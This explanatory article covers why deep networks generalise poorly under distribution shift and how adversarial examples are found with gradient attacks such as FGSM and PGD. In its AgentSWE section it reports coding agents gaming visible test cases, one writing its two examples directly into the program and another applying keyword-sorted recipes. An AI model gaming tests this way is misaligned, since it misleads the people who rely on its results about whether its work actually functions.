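# Why deep networks generalise poorly from large datasets, how sensitive they are to small input changes, and what the remedies require

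## What a network learns and what it means to generalise

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and produces another, such as a score for each possible label. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and a training procedure sets the weights from examples. The result is a mapping that gives an output for every possible input, including inputs that look nothing like the examples. Deep networks now dominate image recognition, speech recognition and language processing, but they often lose accuracy on data unlike their training data, and a change to the input that no person would notice can reverse their output.

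### Training and testing

The building block is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum by zero if it is negative:

output = max(0, w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. A convolutional network, long the usual design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

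Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the network does on examples with known answers. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Stochastic gradient descent then takes a small random batch of examples, works out for every weight how fast the loss on that batch would rise if the weight rose, and moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

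w ← w − λ · ∂L/∂w

L is the average loss on the batch, and the learning rate λ sets the size of the step. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training normally takes many epochs. In *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, Carbonnelle (2022) observes that training with a well-tuned learning rate often reaches the lowest possible loss, although the loss of a deep network has a complicated shape, so this is not guaranteed in general.

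Developers train a language model on text in the same way. The input is a passage, the output is a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next, and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the one that does come next. They then usually train the model further on example answers and on scores that its own answers receive from people, other models or automatic checks.

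A network that fits its training examples may have found the pattern behind them, or it may have stored the answers. To tell which, developers keep back a test set, a separate collection of examples that plays no part in training. The share of unaltered test inputs that the network gets right is its clean accuracy. The theory of the subject, statistical learning theory, treats the training set and the test set as independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution D, and defines the true error of a mapping h as

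L(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y], with the input X and its correct label Y drawn from D.

The test set estimates this probability well. If a network gets 95% of 10,000 test images right, its true accuracy on D very probably lies within half a percentage point of that. The generalisation gap is the difference between training error and true error, and a network generalises, in this standard sense, when the gap is small. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls the shared distribution a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

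Much of the evidence on networks that classify images comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and 50,000 validation images that researchers commonly use as the test set. Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet.

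### Networks can fit random labels

Fitting 50,000 training images perfectly doesn't show that a network has learned anything about what is in them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by replacing every training label with one drawn at random, then training standard image networks with the settings unchanged. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "aeroplane", and there was no rule connecting images to labels for the networks to learn.

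The networks fitted the random labels anyway. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results without regularisation (the usual methods of keeping a mapping simple, such as penalising large weights). On the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

| Network | Number of weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
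| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three fully connected layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One fully connected layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of its random labels without retuning. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks learned whatever pattern was left and memorised the rest.

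Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence of generalisation. Regularisation helps, but it is hardly the reason networks generalise. Image augmentation and a penalty on large weights together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication of the study, reports that test accuracy on ImageNet was still 59.80% without any regularisation.

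The result also undercut the classical explanation, which ran through capacity: roughly, how many different labellings a class of functions is able to fit. If a class is too small to fit arbitrary labels, then a member of it that does fit the data has probably caught something real. The theorems make this exact by bounding the generalisation gap for every function in the class at once, with a bound that loosens as capacity grows. One measure of capacity, the empirical Rademacher complexity, comes close to describing the random-label experiment itself:

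R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Each σᵢ is a coin flip, +1 or −1, and R(H) is the average success of the best function in the class H at matching n such flips. If the class can match any sequence, R(H) reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound becomes trivial. Large networks appear to be able to match any sequence. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, this is 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their small Inception network.

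The two training runs differ only in their labels, so a bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of examples is the same for both. It must allow for the 90-point gap that random labels produced, which makes it useless for explaining the 14-point gap on the true labels. The theorems remain correct, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, but large networks do not meet the condition under which the theorems guarantee anything.

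### Why networks do well on familiar data all the same

Recent explanations look at which of the many mappings that fit the data training actually picks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a flexible network with a mild preference for simple solutions is just what older theory recommends, provided one uses a bound that depends on the particular mapping and not on the whole class. For error rates, one such bound is

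true error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where C is the number of bits in a compressed file of the trained network, n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Random labels show how it works. Fifty thousand random choices among ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces them cannot compress below that size, and the right-hand side exceeds 100%. The bound promises nothing, as it should. A network trained on true labels can in principle be much smaller, though the demand is stiff: to guarantee a gap under 20 points on CIFAR-10 with this simple version, the network would have to fit into roughly 700 bytes. Refined versions need fewer bits, and Wilson points to informative bounds for models with billions of weights.

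Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such a bound is tight only if the mappings that fit the data happen to be compressible, which depends on the data. They add that "simplicity" varies with the language used to describe a function, and that they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of a single mapping to good generalisation without an extra assumption about the problem. This seems right. Wilson's bound still holds, but the question becomes why networks trained on real data come out simple.

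*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but finds no unified framework yet for fully non-linear networks. For two-layer networks, *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent tends towards patterns shared by many examples when the data's geometry makes it hard for neurons to cut the data into many small separate pieces, and favours memorising when the geometry makes this easy. Two popular explanations of generalisation, that training prefers small weights and that it prefers solutions where the loss is flat, each look insufficient alone. *Paper Deep Dive* (Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) reports experiments in which the two preferences conflict and the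 best results come from a balance between them.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Networks trained on the true labels largely agreed with one another on unseen images. When the networks were instead trained on one fixed set of random labels, they came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and disagreed more and more. So real data lead networks with different starting weights to learn a similar mapping, at least on further data of the same kind. All of these bounds assume that new inputs come from the training distribution, and the experiments test on such inputs too.

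### Two different failures

Networks are often used on data unlike their training data, such as images from other cameras or hospitals, or questions phrased in other ways. Any difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift, and the first kind of failure is a loss of accuracy under such a shift. The second is a change in the network's output caused by a perturbation, which is a change to a single input too small to alter what it shows. If someone chose the perturbation to make the network err, the altered input is an adversarial example. People often call a network "robust" when it resists either failure, which can make it seem that fixing one will fix the other.

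CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, handles shift comparatively well but perturbations badly. It was trained to match images with their captions, and it can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet by choosing the category name that best fits each one. Standard networks trained on ImageNet typically lose more than half their accuracy on test sets with natural shifts, such as sketches of the same objects, according to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reported that it reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. Yet an attacker who knows CLIP's weights can make it misclassify an image with a small perturbation, and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes it as highly vulnerable to such attacks. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness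 of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP's advantage over standard networks on natural shifts did not extend to adversarial examples.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports the reverse case. It studied networks trained on perturbed images, which resist small perturbations much better than ordinary networks do. The networks were tested on objects cut out of ImageNet pictures and pasted onto new backgrounds, taken either from the same class of object or from a random one. An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while a ResNet-50 trained on perturbed images lost 18.9%. The perturbation-trained networks also lost proportionately more accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects that people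 took in their own homes. On blurred and noisy images, where the background still matches the object, they did no worse than their lower ordinary accuracy would predict. Both examples are matters of degree, since CLIP does lose some accuracy under shift and the perturbation-trained ResNet can still be fooled, but they show that progress on one failure can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

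A test score estimates L(h), an average over the distribution D, so inputs that D never produces don't affect it. Two mappings that agree on everything D produces will earn the same score, but they can still differ completely on photographs from another source. A larger test set from D only makes the estimate of the same average more precise.

For small changes the difficulty is that the score checks one point in each neighbourhood. The quantity that matters there is

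P[some perturbation δ of size at most ε gives h(X + δ) ≠ Y],

which can be close to 1 while L(h) is close to 0. Take a single CIFAR-10 image and allow each of its 3,072 numbers to go up one step, go down one step or stay put. That gives about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images which a person could not tell apart, and the test set contains one of them. The perturbation that flips the answer may be so rare among them that no random sample would ever include it, but an attacker does not sample at random. With access to the weights, they can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, by the same calculus that trained the network, and search for it directly.

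## Measuring accuracy on data unlike the training set

Measuring a network's accuracy on data unlike its training set means collecting such data and counting the errors. The hard parts are choosing the data and working out whether a low score is due to the network or the test.

### The procedure

A tester first lists the conditions in which people will use the network, including the cameras or scanners, countries, kinds of user and years. Some of these conditions will be rare in the training data and others will be missing altogether. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, illustrate the difference with street signs. Snow is rare in one region's pictures, and a tester can cover it by gathering more snowy ones, whereas moving to another country changes the signs themselves. Drenkow and colleagues noted that networks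 often lost 30–40% of their accuracy on naturally degraded images, and found no formal definition of robustness outside research on adversarial examples. A claim that a network is "robust" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the conditions.

The next step is to collect test data from the place of use and label them by the same rules as the original test set. Nobody should train on these data or tune settings against them. The number of items sets the precision. For n items and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about

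±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

which is at most one point for 10,000 images and ten points for 100. The loss of accuracy is then the score on familiar data minus the score on the new data, for the same network.

An average can hide a serious failure, so the tester also breaks the score down by group: by hospital, camera, country or kind of patient. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst:

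worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P[h(X) = Y, given that X belongs to g]

Suppose 95% of scans come from one scanner and the rest from a second, and the network gets 98% of the first scanner's scans right but only 60% of the second's. Its average accuracy is 96.1% and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. Worst-group accuracy depends on someone identifying the right groups. Small groups also give noisy estimates, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low.

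Finally, people should attempt the same items under the same conditions. If people lose as much accuracy as the network did, the new items are probably harder or badly labelled. If they don't, the network is more likely to be the cause.

### ImageNetV2 and the near-straight line

The mildest shift is to a new test set made in the same way as the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two of the researchers labelled them. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. This second set is known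 as ImageNetV2.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance cannot explain drops of this size in a test of 10,000 images. A more plausible suspect was overfitting to the test set, since researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost a decade. But in that case the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most, and they lost the least. The order of the models hardly changed, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

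ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

(all in percentage points). Each point gained on the old test was worth more than a point on the new one.

A simple model shows how such a line can arise. It assigns each image a difficulty and each network a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy on that set is Φ((s − μ)/√(1 + σ²)). Applying the inverse of Φ to the old and new accuracies makes both linear in s, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. In plain percentages, the line bends near the ends. For example, one method from before deep learning scored 35.1% on the old ImageNet test and 24.1% on the new one, where the straight-line formula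 for plain percentages gives 18.8%. Later studies usually rescale both axes for this reason.

The line gives a baseline for judging remedies. A network that does better on shifted data may simply be a better network all round, in which case it will have moved along the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined

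effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts from familiar data

CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-101 both get 76.2% on ImageNet, and for that score the line predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2. The ResNet-101 gets 64.3%, so its effective robustness is about zero. CLIP gets 70.1%, an effective robustness of 5.7 points, which is mostly due to its training data.

### Larger shifts

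ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a much harder test. Crowd workers photographed household objects, following an app's instructions on which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The instructions broke habits of ordinary photography, in which chairs stand upright and hammers lie on workbenches. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's, and no training images. Leading ImageNet networks of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the shared classes than on ImageNet. Of the two networks with identical ImageNet scores, the ResNet-101 gets 32.6% on ObjectNet and CLIP gets 72.3%. Within a few years, the best image models had closed most of the gap between ImageNet and these two tests. By 2022 CoCa, a Google model that also learned from images and text, had reached 80.7% on ImageNetV2 and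 82.7% on ObjectNet, against 86.3% on ImageNet.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) contains ten datasets with shifts that arise in real work, including wildlife pictures from new camera sites, satellite images from later years and tissue slides from new hospitals. A standard network trained to recognise tumour tissue on slides from three hospitals was right 93.2% of the time on further slides from those hospitals and 70.3% of the time on slides from a hospital not in the training data. In another dataset, networks had to identify toxic online comments. The comments were grouped by whether they were toxic and which religion, race or other identity they mentioned. Average accuracy was 92.2%, and accuracy on the worst group was 56.0%.

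Medical studies since then show that errors need to be broken down by group again at every new site. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital and adjusted the training to even out the error rates between groups of patients. The adjustment worked on other patients from the same hospital. Overall accuracy stayed high on X-rays from elsewhere, but some of the networks again made many more errors on one group than on another, which neither the average nor the original hospital's breakdown would have revealed.

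### Agents on unfamiliar tasks

For a language model, unfamiliar data are often requests that nobody tried during development. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents, which are language models that write and run software on their own, on such requests. In each of 25 tasks, a coding agent must produce another AI agent that meets a written requirement. It starts from scratch in ten tasks, adds features to an existing product in ten, and tries to raise a working agent's score on a known benchmark in five. In the first twenty, the coding agent can test its work on two example cases. The researchers then freeze the result and run it on six hidden cases, which also cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. Another model grades each outcome from 0 to 100.

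The best coding agents averaged 19.1 when building from nothing and 31.6 when adding features. Eleven of the agents built from nothing scored 90 or more on the visible examples at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One coding agent had written its two examples directly into the program. Poor generalisation only partly explains the low scores, because many of these agents barely ran. Wang and colleagues traced 270 hidden-case runs of agents built from nothing and found that 58.1% failed a basic validity check, nearly always by crashing or running out of time.

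The five benchmark tasks give cleaner evidence of overfitting because their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In one of these tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted requests by keyword and applied a prepared recipe to each category it had seen. This approach gained 59.4 points on visible cases and lost 15.1 on hidden ones.

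Wang and colleagues tested no GPT-6 or Claude model, and one model's scores on the same task could vary widely. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts. Still, the results contrast sharply with those on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark in which agents repair existing software from a description of the fault. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best score on that benchmark rose from 4.4% to 97% by September 2026.

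ARC-AGI-3 was built to be unfamiliar to every model. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a set of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and no stated goal, and has to discover both by acting. The 110 private games that produce the official scores and competition results differ on purpose from the 25 public ones. For each completed level the score is

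level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number a typical successful person took. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the person earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a model that matches people on the opening level and gets no further earns 6.7%.

In March 2026 the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, so models were mostly failing the opening levels or completing them with difficulty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of the poor performance to the test software. Under the official setup, no frontier model had got past the first level of one game. GPT-5.6 Sol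 completed all six levels when OpenAI's own software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

ARC Prize now reports results separately for two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup adds the company's own memory features, such as keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports this result along with users' complaints about faults. The remaining figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

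| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Headlines that compare March's 0.5% with November's 100% mix the standard and adapted setups. On the standard setup, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in under nine months. The adapted score is a better guide to what a customer will get, because developers normally sell models with the memory features that setup allows, but the standard score is fairer for comparing companies.

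### How the measurement can mislead

Test items sometimes leak into the training data, so a high score may reflect memory. The leak can be indirect. While checking Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC test, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard colour code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The Foundation concluded that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. Developers can also gain an advantage without the secret items, by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning until puzzles from the secret set are no longer unfamiliar. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million weights, tiny by current standards, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the earlier ARC-AGI-2, which suggests how much specialised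 preparation can raise a score.

Preparation for particular games may not carry over to others. Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it used software that researchers had written around a few public games, but it stayed at 0% on another. Keeping private games unlike public ones therefore gives some protection, but a developer could still have trained a model on a wide range of home-made games in the same style.

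New items can also be harder than the old ones. Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the drop to a statistical error in how the new images were selected. The new test set was meant to match the old one in how readily crowd workers accepted each label. But only a few workers judged each image, so the acceptance rates were rough estimates, and the errors in them biased the selection towards harder images. After correcting for this, they could not account for about 3.6 of the 11.7 points. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five trained people label images from both sets, scoring against carefully revised labels. The people did equally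 well on both sets, but every network did worse on the new one, so harder images do not explain the whole drop.

Faulty benchmark tasks can make scores too low or too high. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, are broken. An automated check flagged 200 tasks and human reviewers flagged 249. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, so correct programs fail and scores fall. Others check so little that incomplete repairs pass, which raises scores.

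How a model compares with humans depends heavily on which humans were tested. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so a typical person would not complete them all. The human action count for a level also leaves out everyone who failed that level. The first ARC test had the same problem. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, two people, about whom nothing more is known, scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles, while 1,729 crowd workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. A model that scored 80% would be above human level if the crowd workers were the standard, but well below it if the two people were.

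### Whether models generalise worse than people

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models that pass very hard tests still make baffling mistakes, such as fixing one bug by introducing another and then fixing that by bringing back the first. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours to have the better career. Sutskever also suspects that companies, perhaps without meaning to, design training tasks with the public tests in mind.

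The ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026 fitted this view well, but the September scores do not. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The number of actions measures how much experience a player needs in an unfamiliar game, so this result bears directly on Sutskever's point about learning from little data. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after launch, so the exact percentage may have changed. Even so, "dramatically worse than people" no longer describes how models cope with new puzzles.

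Sutskever's claim about learning as a whole is harder to settle, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a model gains inside each game, not its earlier practice. If Astra had trained on thousands of similar games, it would still resemble the first student. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize notes that they are less open-ended than the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) accepted that the result was impressive and called the robustness of the ability the key open question. The AgentSWE results support Sutskever's claim, though they come from weaker models.

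Two experiments would do much to settle the matter. In the first, a developer could train two copies of a model, one without puzzle games or similar exercises, and compare them on new games. If the copy trained without them did nearly as well, the ability would be general. Only the large developers can run this test, since only they control the training data. Outsiders could run the second experiment. They would invent a skill after a model's weights are fixed, teach it to the model and to people from the same few examples, and plot accuracy against the number of examples. They would then change the format or the rules slightly and measure how much accuracy the model and the people each lose. If Sutskever is right, people will learn from fewer examples than the model and lose less accuracy when the task changes.

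## Measuring how far small input changes move the output

To measure a network's sensitivity, a tester searches for small changes to a single input that cause an error. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this for several deep networks and coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered inputs they found. Testing a network on photographs from a new camera or hospital instead measures how well it handles inputs unlike those it learned from.

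### The first adversarial examples

For an image x and a wrong label l, the researchers looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l. An exact solution is impractical for a deep network, so they minimised

c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the network grows more confident in the wrong label, and its gradient shows which pixels to alter. They repeated the search with different values of c to find a small change that still produced the label l.

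The search succeeded on every image tried. For AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the average change was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. In the published examples, AlexNet labels every altered picture an ostrich. On MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

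Szegedy and colleagues tested whether perturbations made to fool one network also fool others. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half and a third, with the same layers as the first, on the second half. Test images altered to fool the first network fooled the second 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time. Noise of the same size produced error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, hardly above normal. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% for the second network and 43% for the third, while noise of that size still caused under 3%. A perturbation just large enough to fool one network is therefore often too small to fool another, but enlarging it in the same direction can work. An attacker without access to a network's weights can train a substitute, find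 perturbations that fool it, and use somewhat larger versions on the original. These were small digit classifiers, and the group had only tentative results on transfer for convolutional networks.

### Steep, not discontinuous

The paper concluded that deep networks learn mappings that are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent". Strictly, the class scores are continuous but steep, so a small change in the input can move them a lot. A function is discontinuous if its output jumps at some point however small the change in its input. A standard network only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers by zero. These operations are all continuous, so the scores are too, and a small enough perturbation moves them as little as one likes. The label does jump where one score overtakes another, but that happens in every classifier.

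The Lipschitz constant puts a number on steepness. Writing z(x) for the scores, it is the smallest L for which

‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

Each layer has such a constant, and the product of the layers' constants is an upper limit on the whole network's. Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits between 2.75 and 11 for AlexNet's eight main layers, which multiply to about 790,000. The true constant may be far lower, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. A large product therefore does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out wherever the margin is wide enough. Some engineers design networks to keep this limit small.

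### Which changes count

A sensitivity figure means little until the tester says which perturbations count. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this explicit by defining a set S of allowed perturbations around each input. Researchers usually define S by one of two measures of size, or norms:

maximum change: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

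Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

On CIFAR-10, the usual limits on a perturbation are 8/255 for the maximum change to any one number and 0.5 for the Euclidean length. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. However, the Euclidean limit allows a single number to change by half its full range, about sixteen times the maximum-change limit. A network can therefore withstand every perturbation within one limit and still fail on some within the other. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network gets right under every perturbation in the chosen set S.

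Real attackers need not respect either limit. The writer of a malicious program can change the file as much as they like, as long as it still works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) accepts this but defends the norms as a well-defined exercise, on the grounds that a network that fails on tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. High robust accuracy, however, is only weak evidence that a network will be safe in real use.

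### Why random noise misses the worst case

Adding random noise to each image and counting the errors is an obvious test, but the perturbation that flips an answer may be too rare for it to find. A linear score shows how rare. The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

with n = 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image. Let every weight be 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and let each input move by at most 8/255. The worst perturbation raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so that every movement pushes the score the same way:

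worst change = 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If coin flips decide the direction of each movement, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical change grows only with the square root of n:

typical random change = √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The worst perturbation moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one, although both change every input by the same amount. If the answer changes once the score has moved by 0.5, the worst perturbation easily changes it, while a random one has a chance below 1 in 10¹⁷⁹ of doing so. No feasible amount of testing with random noise would find the error. The ratio grows with the size of the input, reaching 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

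Random tests miss even much more common failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. This argument shows that a tester has to search for the worst case, although deep networks are not linear and how much of their sensitivity it explains is a separate question.

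### Searching with the gradient

An attack that finds an error proves that the network fails on that image. An attack that finds none proves nothing, because a better one might succeed. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound:

robust accuracy ≤ share of test images on which the attack fails

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every input by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss:

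x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

For a linear score with two classes, this is exactly the worst perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient changes during the step, so a direction that raises the loss at x may no longer raise it by the end. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn against relying on this method alone, since many defences stop it almost completely but fail against stronger attacks.

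Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each. For a maximum-change limit it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the allowed set.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the allowed set, by clipping any input that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid pixel range.
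5. Repeat, often for between ten and a thousand steps, then start again from other random points.

The image counts as robust only if every run fails. When the limit is on Euclidean length, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens any perturbation that exceeds the limit.

PGD can stop at a local peak of the loss while a higher one exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this is by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist. The conjecture held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 network, as later attacks lowered its robust accuracy only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

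Those later attacks form AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it to correct two weaknesses in PGD, one of which is the fixed step size. AutoAttack's version of PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

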